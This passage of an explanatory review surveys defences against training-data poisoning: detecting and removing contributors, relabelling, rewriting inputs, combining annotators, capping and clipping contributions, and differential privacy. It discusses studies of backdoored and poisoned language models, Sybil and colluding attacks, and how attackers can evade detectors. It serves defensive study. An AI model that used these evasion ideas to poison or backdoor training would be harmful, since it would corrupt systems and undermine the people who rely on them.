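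These simulations also favour removing everything, because each device was either wholly honest or wholly bad. Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion between sources to future work, but it could be a serious problem for a method that tests one group at a time. If two accounts send the same poisoned data, removing either one may change little while the other remains, so both could pass the test.

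### Comparing contributors with each other

An operator with no trusted data can look for contributors who differ from the majority. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, designed a defence of this kind for systems in which the server receives only model updates, with noise added for privacy. Most of the numbers in an update look much the same whether or not the sender is poisoning the model. AUROR first finds the numbers that do differ:

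1. For each number in the update, split the users into two clusters, using the first ten rounds of training.
2. Keep the number as "indicative" if the centres of the two clusters are further apart than a set threshold.
3. For each indicative number, treat the users in the smaller cluster as suspicious.
4. Exclude users who were suspicious on more than half of the indicative numbers, and train the model without them.

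Removing a user's contributions only after repeated suspicion protects honest users whose data is unusual in one or two ways. In one test with 64 indicative numbers, two honest users each fell in the smaller cluster three times, far below the 32 that would have put them at risk of removal.

Shen and colleagues simulated 30 users with 2,000 images of handwritten digits each. The malicious users filled their share with copies of one digit labelled as another. When 30% of users did this, the model mistook the first digit for the second 96% of the time on average. Their defence, AUROR, identified every malicious user when they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. With AUROR, the attack success rate fell below 5%, and accuracy dropped by at most three percentage points.

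Attackers who mixed good and bad data did better. When 20% of users were malicious, AUROR caught all of them if they each poisoned a fifth of their images. It caught none if they poisoned 14%, and the attack then succeeded 34% of the time. Shen and colleagues consider that rate too low to serve the attacker's purpose, which may be true for handwritten digits but probably isn't for road signs. Removing everything from these users would also have discarded about 1,720 honest images per user, along with 280 poisoned ones.

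### A test on a working system

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated contributors. The Finnish security company F-Secure tested the approach on data from its customers' computers, as part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data. *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020) reports the research, and *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes it for a wider audience.

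The model in question looks for signs of intrusion in the way programs start other programs. Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command prompt, but Word very rarely starts the command prompt. When it does, someone may have opened a malicious attachment. Leaving out some small constants, the score for a pair of programs is

score = share of all launches that are this pair ÷ (share started by this parent × share that start this child)

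A low score means two common programs form a rare pair. The model sorts scores into ten categories, from 1 for ordinary launches to 10 for the most anomalous. Each client (a computer that runs the software) regularly sends its counts to the server, which adds them up to make a new model.

An attacker who controls a client can try to make a planned intrusion look ordinary. Marchal and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In an inflation attack, the client reports a huge false count for the pair the attacker intends to use. In a flooding attack, it reports many other rare pairs so that the attacker's pair no longer stands out.

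Their detector reduces each submission to 18 numbers, two for each category from 2 to 10. One is the share of the client's launches that fall in the category, and the other is the share taken up by the category's most frequent pair. The detector fits an ellipse around the values from clients presumed benign and discards any submission outside it. For the attack tests, it learned from 18,291 submissions collected over a week in September 2020.

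Marchal and colleagues tested their detector on 3,149 submissions from one day, 1,000 of which they had poisoned. Each poisoned submission represented a separate attempt by a lone attacker. The researchers repeated the test for five pairs of programs and compared their detector with an adapted version of AUROR.

| Test | F-Secure's detector | AUROR |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation: poisoned submissions caught | All 1,000 | 87–100% |
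| Inflation: precision | About 85% | About 70% |
| Flooding: poisoned submissions caught | All 1,000 | 93–96% for most pairs |
| Flooding: precision | Over 99.5% | As low as 62% |

Catching 87% is less useful than it sounds, because a lone attacker needs only one submission to get through. Patel points out that an attacker can also probe for the kinds of submissions that go undetected.

Both detectors would have lower precision if attacks were rarer, because almost a third of the submissions in these tests were poisoned. At 85% precision, F-Secure's detector flags about 176 honest clients along with the 1,000 poisoned ones. If it made the same 176 mistakes on a day with one attacker, its precision would be under 1%. The detector learned only from benign clients, so the type of attack should make little difference to which honest clients it flags. Its much higher precision against flooding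 may therefore be due to a different setting.

Marchal and colleagues also tried keeping every client and combining the counts in ways that resist extreme values, such as taking the median or discarding the largest counts before averaging. Taking the median and discarding the top half of the counts both worked against an inflation attack by a single client. When five clients shared the attack, these methods failed in almost every case. The only pair they protected was one that five honest clients had also reported, and they failed on that pair too when there were ten attackers.

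Five clients out of 3,149 could do this because few computers ever launch the pairs that attackers care about. Between one and five honest clients reported each pair in the test, so five attackers could match or outnumber them. An honest majority across the whole system gives little protection if most honest contributors submit no data about the item under attack.

F-Secure's detector did not depend on which other clients reported a pair. Marchal and colleagues spread inflation attacks over 5, 10, 20 and 50 clients, and the detector missed only one poisoned submission, in a test with 50 clients. AUROR missed more than half of the poisoned submissions in two of the attacks and wrongly flagged over 500 benign clients. AUROR always splits clients into two clusters, so when only a few are malicious, the smaller cluster also includes many honest ones.

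A defence can also damage the model when nobody is attacking it. In the system Marchal and colleagues studied, removing some contributors altogether did less of this damage than limiting all of them. They applied each defence to benign submissions only and measured how far the average pair moved from its usual category. The average change was 0.14 for their detector and 0.26 for AUROR, even though the two had discarded a few hundred honest submissions. It was 0.75 for normalisation, which scales every client's counts to the same total, and higher still for the median. With the median, some rare pairs could move from category 6 to category 1, which is what the attacker wants.

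### Three months of live submissions

The last test was a three-month trial on live submissions, which averaged over 40,000 a day. The detector learned from about 250,000 submissions gathered over seven days and then ran without retraining. It discarded between 0.05% and 0.2% of submissions, or roughly 20 to 80 a day. These contained 0.02% to 0.15% of all program launches, so the discarded clients were less active than average.

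The trial used a more lenient detector setting than the inflation tests. Marchal and colleagues had compared the two settings in an earlier experiment with 4,500 poisoned submissions and 500 honest ones. The stricter setting caught every poisoned submission and flagged 14 honest ones, while the lenient setting caught 4,477 poisoned submissions and flagged one honest submission. The perfect detection in the attack tests and the low discard rate in the trial therefore came from different settings, although the lenient one caught nearly as many poisoned submissions in the earlier experiment.

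F-Secure knew of no attacks during the trial. Most discarded submissions were one-offs from different clients, but a few dozen clients each had between 10 and 45 discarded. The researchers looked into 20 of these clients.

| What the client was doing | Number of clients |
|---|---|
| Server running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Running rare, harmless software that launches many programs | 4 |
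| Running newly installed monitoring software, with no history yet | 3 |
| Installing or updating software, or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Nothing unusual | 1 |
| Undergoing a penetration test, an authorised trial attack | 2 |
| Unusual work, such as malware analysis | 1 |
| Malfunctioning and launching the same program repeatedly | 1 |

The first 16 were benign. Patel considers the other four correct removals, since their data would have taught the model to treat attack behaviour as normal, but none of the 20 was a malicious contributor. The company under a penetration test, for example, was an honest contributor whose data the model should not have learned from that week. F-Secure's system suited such cases because it discarded submissions and did not ban clients, so a client could contribute again as soon as its behaviour returned to normal.

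That helps the five servers less, because maintenance is normal for them. If the detector keeps discarding their submissions, the model has fewer chances to learn that maintenance tasks are harmless.

The study covers one company and one simple model based on counting. The same team devised the attacks and chose the 18 numbers used to expose them, and nobody tested an attacker who knew those numbers and tried to stay inside the ellipse. The trial included no known attacks, so it could measure how many honest submissions the detector discards but not how many real attacks it would stop. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that automatic removal can run for months with little harm to the model, provided it removes very little and each removal is brief.

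### Excluding clients from federated learning

Most of the recent work on removing contributors is about federated learning. The server usually excludes a client by leaving its update out of the current round, which is closer to F-Secure's daily discards than to a ban.

Some methods exclude honest clients by design. In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) split each client's update into small fragments, count how many are outliers, and exclude the clients with the most. The server has to set the number of exclusions beforehand, so it would exclude that many clients even if there were no attack. The researchers advise setting this number high, because a low number leaves attackers in. In their tests, 5 of 50 clients were malicious and the server excluded 10, removing all 5 attackers and 5 honest clients.

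The exclusions did no visible harm to the model. Attack success fell from between 67% and 90% to between 0% and 23%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. But the attacks came when training was almost complete and honest updates were nearly cancelling each other out, so losing five of them made little difference. The method also relies on honest clients holding roughly similar data. If one client in fifty is a hospital, its data could differ enough from the others' to put it among the ten excluded every time.

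Newer methods try to accommodate honest clients whose data differs from other clients' data. *GShield* (2025) groups updates that point in similar directions and builds a statistical model of normal behaviour from them. Its designers say it needs neither clean reference data nor advance knowledge of the attackers.

These defences usually depend on an honest majority, but not always of the same group of clients. *SCRUB-FL* requires that fewer than half of all clients are malicious, which it describes as a standard assumption in the field. *FAROS* (2026) requires an honest majority among the clients that the server picks at random for each round, which is harder to guarantee. If 20% of a large pool is malicious and the server picks ten clients, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about 3% of rounds. If 40% of the pool is malicious, that rises to about 37%. One such round can be enough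 for an attack to succeed, since the attackers in Mi and colleagues' tests scaled up their updates to replace the whole model in a single round.

False positives remain common when clients' data differs. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that their method wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31–32% for the closest rival of similar effectiveness. Attack success stayed below 2.1% on all their datasets. With either method, a server that removed every flagged client would lose the wrongly flagged honest clients from that round.

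Partly for this reason, some designers no longer exclude flagged clients entirely. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) flags clients whose loss stalls or jumps from one round to the next, but keeps them in training. Its tests used only handwritten digits. Abacha and colleagues replace the flagged update with a scaled-down update from a similar, unflagged client.

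## Can suspicious data be corrected instead of discarded?

Replacing a flagged update with a scaled-down substitute is a form of correction. Operators can also correct ordinary data by changing a label, editing a text or image, or using several people's answers to settle a disputed label. Correction works best when the operator has good independent evidence of the right value. Otherwise it can add new errors, which are harder to notice than a missing example.

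### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

One simple automatic correction assumes that similar examples should have the same label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, designed it for attackers who can change labels but not the examples themselves. The algorithm does the following for each example:

1. Find the k other examples nearest to it.
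2. Work out what share of them have the most common label.
3. If the share is at least a set threshold, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose k is 10 and the threshold is 0.8. The buggy mail app has turned a user's "spam" report on a pill advert into "not spam", but nine of the ten nearest messages are labelled "spam". The share is 0.9, so the algorithm changes the label back to "spam". With seven "spam" neighbours, it would leave the label alone. Eight would be enough under the original rule, which accepts a share equal to the threshold. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* gives a version in which the share must exceed the threshold, so eight would not be enough.

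The pharmacist's genuine messages resemble pill adverts, so most of their neighbours may be spam, in which case the algorithm would relabel her messages as spam.

The rule can also spread an attacker's labels. Suppose the pill seller sends eight nearly identical adverts labelled "not spam", and an honest user reports a similar advert as "spam". The ten nearest neighbours of her report are the seller's eight adverts and two honest "spam" reports, so the share for "not spam" is 0.8 and the algorithm reverses her correct label. It keeps the seller's labels because each of his adverts has his seven other adverts and three honest reports as neighbours, and the largest share, 0.7, is below the threshold.

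Paudice and colleagues suggest that operators can repeat the algorithm until no more labels change, but repeating it can spread the error further. Another honest "spam" report might have seven of the seller's adverts, the newly reversed report and two correct reports as neighbours. The first pass leaves its label unchanged because the share of neighbours labelled "not spam" is 0.7, but the second pass reverses it because the share has risen to 0.8. The seller's eight adverts have now produced ten wrong labels, two of them on reports from people unconnected to him.

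Paudice and colleagues leave attacks that use colluding points to future work. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, 2018) found that placing poisoned points close together also evades some detectors that operators use to delete data.

Relabelling did well against an attack without this kind of clustering. Paudice and colleagues tested it on breast cancer, handwritten digit (1s and 7s) and spam data, with only 100 training examples at a time. Their attack chose the labels whose reversal would do the most damage. Reversing 20% of the training labels multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the cancer and spam data and very slightly higher on the digits.

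These results came from a threshold of 0.5. With two possible labels, the more common one always has at least half the neighbours, so the algorithm replaced every label with the local majority. Higher thresholds change fewer honest labels, but they gave less protection in the experiments. The operator also needed 100 trusted examples to choose k. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

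### Confident learning

Another way to find wrong labels is to compare them with a model's predictions. A model may have memorised the wrong labels in its own training data, so Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use predictions for examples that the model has not seen:

1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction.
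2. For each label, take the examples that carry it and average the probability that the model gives it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each example, find the labels whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the likely true label.
4. Count how often each given label occurs with each likely one. Examples where the two differ are suspected errors.

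Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "spam" and 0.7 for "not spam". A message labelled "not spam" is a suspected error if the model gives it a 0.93 probability of being spam, but not if the model gives it 0.85, because the model is usually more confident than that about spam. A message labelled "spam" is a suspected error if the model gives it a 0.75 probability of being "not spam". Separate thresholds prevent the method from assigning too many examples to a label that the model tends to be overconfident about.

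The method suggests a new label for each suspected error, but Northcutt and colleagues delete these examples instead of relabelling them. They note that repeated relabelling can have trouble converging. Training on the cleaned data gave better results than seven rival methods on CIFAR photographs and moderately improved accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection. These results come from deletion, so they don't show that an operator could safely adopt the suggested labels.

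Some suspected errors have no obvious correction. Confident learning estimated that 645 missile images in ImageNet had the label "projectile", but a missile is a projectile, so the fault is in the overlapping categories. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors that people recognised.

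Confident learning assumes that the chance of a particular labelling error depends only on the true class. It can allow for leopards being mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but it treats every leopard photograph as equally likely to be mislabelled. This assumption fits the buggy app reasonably well, because the app reverses reports whatever the message says. The pill seller breaks the assumption by mislabelling only his own adverts. If he sends enough of them, the model learns his labels and predicts them even for the adverts left out of training.

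### Rewriting the input

In a backdoor attack, the trigger is in the input, so operators can try to remove it and keep the rest. *SemPurify* (2026) describes several methods for images. One looks for conspicuous triggers and adds strong noise where it finds them. Another uses an image-generating model to restore what the cleaning removed, but this can alter fine detail. For example, cleaning a road sign might remove the yellow sticker that acts as the trigger, but the model might then restore a blurred "30" as "80".

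*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to clean text before a trained classifier labels it, rather than to clean training data. The language model paraphrases the text, summarises it, or translates it into another language and back. Rewording can break a trigger that depends on a rare word or an odd sentence structure. The classifier can also label all three versions and use the majority label. Of the three methods, summarising worked best in the paper's experiments.

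In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) rewrite training data before fine-tuning. For each example, their software finds similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. It then gives the example and these texts to a language model with an instruction to write a safe version, which replaces the original.

They tested this with five backdoor attacks on four language models. The table shows the average attack success rate with and without rewriting. It also shows average scores, calculated from the published results, on seven standard benchmarks after training on a separate, unpoisoned dataset. All figures are percentages.

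| Model | Attack success, original text | Attack success, rewritten text | Benchmark average, original text | Benchmark average, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5 | 31.2 | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1 | 30.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7 | 16.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 44.6 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Across the four models, attack success fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Plain paraphrasing, without the harmless examples, reduced it to 41.0%. The extra time was modest. In one test, the total for rewriting, training and running the model rose from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes.

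Paraphrasing was much less effective against poison that had no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt trained the models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, which made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with such requests rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. With plain paraphrasing the figure was 73.3%, probably because a harmful answer in different words is still harmful. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced it to 33.4%, still far above the original 2.1%.

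The benchmark scores are encouraging, but they measure general knowledge, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, not whether rewriting removes the unusual material that a contributor like the pharmacist adds. Steering text towards harmless examples also suits a chatbot better than a spam filter. If the software turns a pill advert into a polite message but keeps the label "spam", the filter learns to block polite messages.

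Some data poisoning attacks still work after the data is rewritten. In *Phantom Transfer*, having another model paraphrase every answer in the training data usually weakened the attack but did not stop it.

The rewriting model can also introduce its own bias. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a language model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, despite strict filtering for faithful paraphrases and even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect with a preference for tigers. If an operator rewrites a whole dataset with one model, that model affects every example, so it needs at least as much checking as any contributor.

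### Combining several people's answers

When several people have labelled the same item, the operator can work out a label from their answers. A majority vote is the simplest way, but it counts a careless annotator (a person who labels data) as much as a careful one. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. The calculation usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps:

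1. **Estimate the error rates.** Treat the current labels as true, and count how often each annotator calls spam "not spam" and the reverse.
2. **Estimate the labels.** Use those error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item, given the answers it received.

The new labels change the error rates, which change the labels again, so the steps repeat until the results settle. After the first round the labels are probabilities, and a message that is 80% likely to be spam counts as 0.8 of a spam message in the error rates. For each possible label, the second step calculates

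score = how common the label is × the chance of each annotator's answer if that label is true

with one such chance for every annotator, all multiplied together. Dividing each score by the total of the scores turns them into probabilities.

Suppose spam and ordinary mail are equally common. An annotator who is right 95% of the time labels a message "spam", and two others who are each right 60% of the time label it "not spam". The equal shares cancel out, so the score for "spam" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the score for "not spam" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The message is therefore about 89% likely to be spam, despite the majority vote. The model can even learn from someone whose app reverses every answer, because an annotator who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right.

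The standard model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but Sybil accounts are coordinated. If five Sybil accounts and four honest users label the same hundred adverts, and the Sybils all give the same answers, those answers win every majority vote. The first step then estimates that the Sybils make no mistakes and the honest users make many, so the second step returns the Sybils' answers with greater confidence.

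The model also assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same for every item. An attacker can answer honestly on a thousand messages and lie about the ten he cares about. The pharmacist may be the only annotator who can recognise a genuine medicine order, but the model doesn't account for her being more reliable on those messages than on others.

Combining answers also requires several people to see the same item. A company that hires annotators can arrange this, but it has to pay for several labels per item. A mail provider usually can't, because most private messages have only one recipient who could report them. It can, however, compare reports on bulk mail.

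### Discard, repair or leave alone

*Navigating Data Errors in Machine Learning Pipelines*, a tutorial by Karlaš, Salimi and Schelter, compares discarding faulty data, repairing it and ignoring the fault. Repair here means manual checking, which may include collecting the data again. The table adds automatic correction, which is cheaper but introduces its own errors.

| Choice | Labour | Data lost | New errors |
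|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Little | Everything deleted, including honest examples | No false values, but gaps that can skew the data |
| Repair by hand | Often a lot | Little or none | Few, if the checker can find out the true value |
| Correct automatically | Little, once the software works | The original value, unless the operator keeps a copy | One for every wrong correction |
| Leave alone | None | None | None, but existing errors may harm the model |

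Karlaš and colleagues recommend making whichever removals or repairs would improve the model most. Some errors don't affect the result. If the spam filter makes the same decisions whether the pharmacist's report says "spam" or "not spam", nobody needs to find out which label is correct.

In principle, an operator could check this by training a model on every plausible version of the data, but twenty disputed reports with two possible labels each give over a million versions. For missing values, Karlaš and colleagues describe a shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers. It finds the predictions that stay the same whatever the missing values are, and ranks the values most worth checking. It works only with numerical data. Similar tests exist for some linear models, but neural networks need other methods.

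They also argue that perfect repair is impossible. Filling in a missing value is always a guess, and a source can be wrong so consistently that its errors can't be detected from the data. A model trained on one plausible repair can look accurate and still make different decisions from one trained on another plausible repair.

### Wrong corrections

A wrong correction can do more harm than a wrong removal, because it replaces a true value with a false one that the model then learns from. Suppose a spam filter learns about pharmacy mail from six messages labelled "not spam" and four labelled "spam", all correctly. Deleting two of the six by mistake leaves four of each. Relabelling those two as "spam" leaves four "not spam" and six "spam", so the filter now leans towards blocking pharmacy mail.

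Reversing a label shifts the balance between correct and wrong labels twice as far as deleting it, whether the flag is right or wrong. By this simple measure, reversal helps more than deletion if over half the flags are right, and does more harm if fewer than half are. The detector described earlier flagged 90 malicious reports and 999 honest ones, and missed ten malicious ones. Suppose all 100 malicious reports have the wrong label and the honest ones have the right label. Deleting everything flagged would leave ten wrong labels and lose 999 honest reports. Reversing every flagged label would leave 1,009 wrong labels, about ten times the original 100.

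When there are more than two possible labels, software can correctly flag a label as wrong and still replace it with another wrong one. If an image of a leopard is labeled "jaguar" and the software changes the label to "cheetah", the error remains, whereas deleting the image would have removed it. Automatic correction therefore needs good evidence for the new value as well as evidence against the old one. Cleaning may also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

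Because corrections can be wrong, the operator should keep the original value and a log of each change, including when and why it was made and which person or rule made it. If a relabelling rule was faulty throughout March, the operator can find the labels it changed, restore the originals and retrain the filter.

The original labels are also evidence about the people who sent them. If the provider changes the pill seller's "not spam" labels to "spam", his history starts to look like an honest user's, and the provider may find nothing wrong when it checks his account as a whole.

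## How much protection does a limit on every contributor give?

An operator who can't tell which contributors are bad can still limit how much each contributor affects the model. The operator then needs no detector and accuses nobody, but also restricts honest contributors. Such limits work well against one contributor who sends a lot, but much less well against someone who controls many accounts.

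### A cap on examples

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's anti-abuse work, describes spammers who tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". They made at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The overview advises operators to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. Operators can cap the number of examples from each user, or give a user's examples less weight as their number grows.

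Suppose 990 honest users send the mail provider 10 reports each, another 10 honest users send 500 each, and the pill seller sends 5,000 from one account. The seller supplies 25.1% of the 19,900 reports. If the provider uses at most 20 reports from each account, his share falls to 20 out of 10,120, or 0.2%. The cap also removes 480 reports from each of the ten busiest honest users, for a total of 4,800, or 32% of the honest users' reports.

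The seller can respond by opening more accounts. With 170 accounts sending 20 reports each, he supplies 3,400 of 13,500 reports, slightly more than his old share. The table shows the same calculation for other caps.

| Cap per account | Seller's share with one account | Honest data discarded | Accounts he needs to regain 25.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | None | 1 |
| 500 | 3.2% | None | 10 |
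| 100 | 0.9% | 27% | 37 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 32% | 170 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% | 336 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 66% | 336 |

A cap of 500 removes no honest data and cuts the seller's share by seven eighths. Lowering the cap from 10 to 5 discards half of the remaining honest data without reducing the seller's share. At a cap of 10, every honest user and every one of the seller's accounts has already reached the limit, so his share depends only on how many accounts he has.

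The cap makes the attack more expensive because one person who could otherwise send 5,000 reports with a script may have to pay for 170 accounts. Bursztein warns that the widespread use of a related limit, on how often an attacker can test a filter, is a major reason why people trade accounts and internet addresses on underground forums. The protection a cap gives therefore depends on the price of an account, which the provider can raise by detecting Sybil accounts.

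The cap also has to cover the whole training set. If a cap of 20 reports resets every night and the provider trains on the last 250 nights, one account can still supply 5,000 reports. Capping each internet address as well as each account makes extra accounts less useful, but if a hospital's 200 employees share an address, they also share one cap.

Giving each additional report from a user less weight avoids a sharp cutoff. For example, if a user's first report counts as 1, the second as a half and the third as a third, then 10 reports from one user count as 2.9, 500 as 6.8 and 5,000 as 9.1. The seller ends up with 0.3% of the total weight, and the provider keeps every honest report. But if he spreads his 5,000 reports over 500 accounts, his share rises to 33%.

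A small share of the data can still do damage, because some attacks on language models depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion. Researchers have also shown that feedback from a few users can alter a language model.

### Clipping updates

In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' examples, so it can't count them. The original averaging method weights each client's update by the number of examples the client claims to have. If 29 clients claim 100 examples each and an attacker claims 10,000, the attacker's update gets 78% of the weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for federated learning, prevents this by giving every client equal weight.

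The attacker can still scale up the update itself, as the attackers in Mi and colleagues' tests did. If the server averages 30 updates, he can multiply his by 30 to cancel out the averaging.

Clipping stops this by limiting the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The server multiplies every update by

min(1, C ÷ length of the update)

where C is the limit. With C = 3, an update of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and an update of length 2 stays as it is. The direction does not change. No update is longer than C after clipping, so if m of n equally weighted clients are attackers, they can shift the average by at most

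m × C ÷ n

compared with sending updates of zero. One attacker among 30 clients can shift it by at most 0.1 when C is 3.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported encouraging early results from limiting the length of each update. The test used handwritten digits from 3,383 people. In each round, the server picked 30 clients, including one attacker who wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the limit and trained his update to stay within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model helped.

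Sun and colleagues noted that their attacker might not have used the best possible strategy. Honest clients in their tests also had correctly labelled copies of the targeted digits, which helped correct the model. Dao and colleagues later tried stronger attacks, with 10% of all clients malicious. The malicious clients either took part in a single round and scaled up their updates, or trained on partly poisoned data whenever the server picked them during a 300-round period. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack period. An adaptive trigger is one that the attacker adjusts to suit the current model.

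| Attack | Data | Plain average | Clipping | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled up | Photographs | 99.4 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.8 |
| One round, scaled up | Handwriting | 87.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sustained, fixed trigger | Photographs | 58.2 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 82.6 |
| Sustained, fixed trigger | Handwriting | 65.2 | 66.9 | 26.4 | 85.6 |
| Sustained, adaptive trigger | Photographs | 96.9 | 90.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
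| Sustained, adaptive trigger | Handwriting | 60.1 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 86.2 |

Clipping stopped the attacks that needed very long updates but made little difference to the sustained ones, because an attacker with many rounds doesn't need a long update in any of them. The limit of m × C ÷ n applies to each round separately, so a shift of 0.1 per round can total 10 after 100 rounds if every malicious update points in the same direction and nothing offsets them.

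The number of attackers matters as much as C. For the same C, attackers who control 10% of clients can shift the average three times as far as an attacker who controls one client in 30. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that adding attackers raised the success rate of backdoors in every configuration they measured, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average.

Clipping helped the model recover sooner. With a fixed trigger on the photographs, the backdoor kept working more than half the time for 263 rounds after the attack ended under plain averaging, 127 rounds under clipping and six under the median.

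Choosing C is difficult because honest updates change in length during training. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a version that uses the median of the clients' updates as the limit. If that means their median length, the server shortens about half of all updates in every round, even without an attack. Secure aggregation makes any limit harder to enforce, because it hides individual updates from the server. Sun and colleagues suggest that each client could send a cryptographic proof that its update is within the limit, but doing this efficiently was still a research problem in 2019.

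### Medians and trimmed means

Clipping limits the length of a whole update, while the median and the trimmed mean are calculated separately for each model parameter. The server sorts the values that clients sent for that parameter. For the median, it takes the middle value, and for the trimmed mean, it removes the b smallest and b largest values and averages the rest, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) describes. With b = 1, the trimmed mean of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 900 is the average of 2, 2 and 3, or about 2.3.

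An attacker who sends 900 therefore has no more effect than one who sends 4. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) proves a limit on the damage. If at most b of the m values are malicious, and b is less than half of m, the trimmed mean differs from the honest average by no more than

3b ÷ (m − 2b) × the largest honest deviation

where the last term is the distance between the honest average and the honest value furthest from it. With 30 clients and b = 3, the first part is 9 ÷ 24, or 0.375. With b = 6 it is 1, and the formula adds nothing, because the trimmed mean always lies between the lowest and highest honest values anyway.

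The formula shows that protection depends on how closely honest clients' values agree. If those values range widely, an attacker can stay within the range and still move the result. Dao and colleagues similarly attribute the failures against sustained attacks to malicious updates that differed only slightly from honest ones. In all four of those rows, the attack did better against the trimmed mean than against the plain average, possibly because trimming removed honest values that would have counteracted the backdoor.

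Both methods also need enough honest clients to report each value, which is why five clients could defeat the median in F-Secure's tests. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) explains the same problem in product recommendation systems. An honest user's device sends values only for items in that user's history, and most items have few users. In the two datasets the paper examines, the most popular 15% of items account for more than half of all interactions.

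Suppose only eight of 1,000 users send values for an obscure song, and five of those eight are fake accounts. If the server takes the median of the eight values, the fake accounts determine it, although they are only 0.5% of all users. If the server also counts the other 992 users as zeros, the median is zero and the model learns nothing about the song, even from the honest users.

As with *FAROS*, protection depends on which clients take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a median does not necessarily fail when attackers pass a threshold, because the result also depends on the values they send. A trimmed mean that always drops the three highest and three lowest values has 24 left when 30 clients respond, but only one when seven respond.

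Even with no attackers, these rules can remove the influence of honest minorities. If 27 phones send 0 for a parameter linked to the name of a medicine and three pharmacists' phones send 5, the mean is 0.5 and the median is 0. The model learns nothing from the pharmacists about that word, even though the server has not flagged them. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes the same problem when half the data belongs to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median then reflects only the two largest classes. The paper also proves that in some simple settings where ordinary training reaches the best model, training with the median never does, however many honest clients take part.

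### A guarantee from random noise

The tests above cover only the attacks that researchers tried. User-level differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds for any attack. Its original purpose is to hide whether a particular person's data was in the training set, by adding random noise to the result. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, define it by comparing two datasets that are the same except that one also contains all of one user's data. For any set of possible models, it requires that

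chance with one dataset ≤ e^ε × chance with the other

whichever of the two comes first. Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If one user can hardly change the result, one attacker can't either.

The rule applies once for each added contributor, so k of them can together multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and there is a 1% chance that training produces a filter that lets the seller's adverts through. Five added accounts can raise this chance to at most 1.65%. With 50, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

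The guarantee has to apply to users rather than single examples. Amin and colleagues note that much of the theory assumes one example per user. If the guarantee for one example is ε = 0.1 and an account sends 50, that account can multiply the chance of a given outcome by up to about 148 (e^5).

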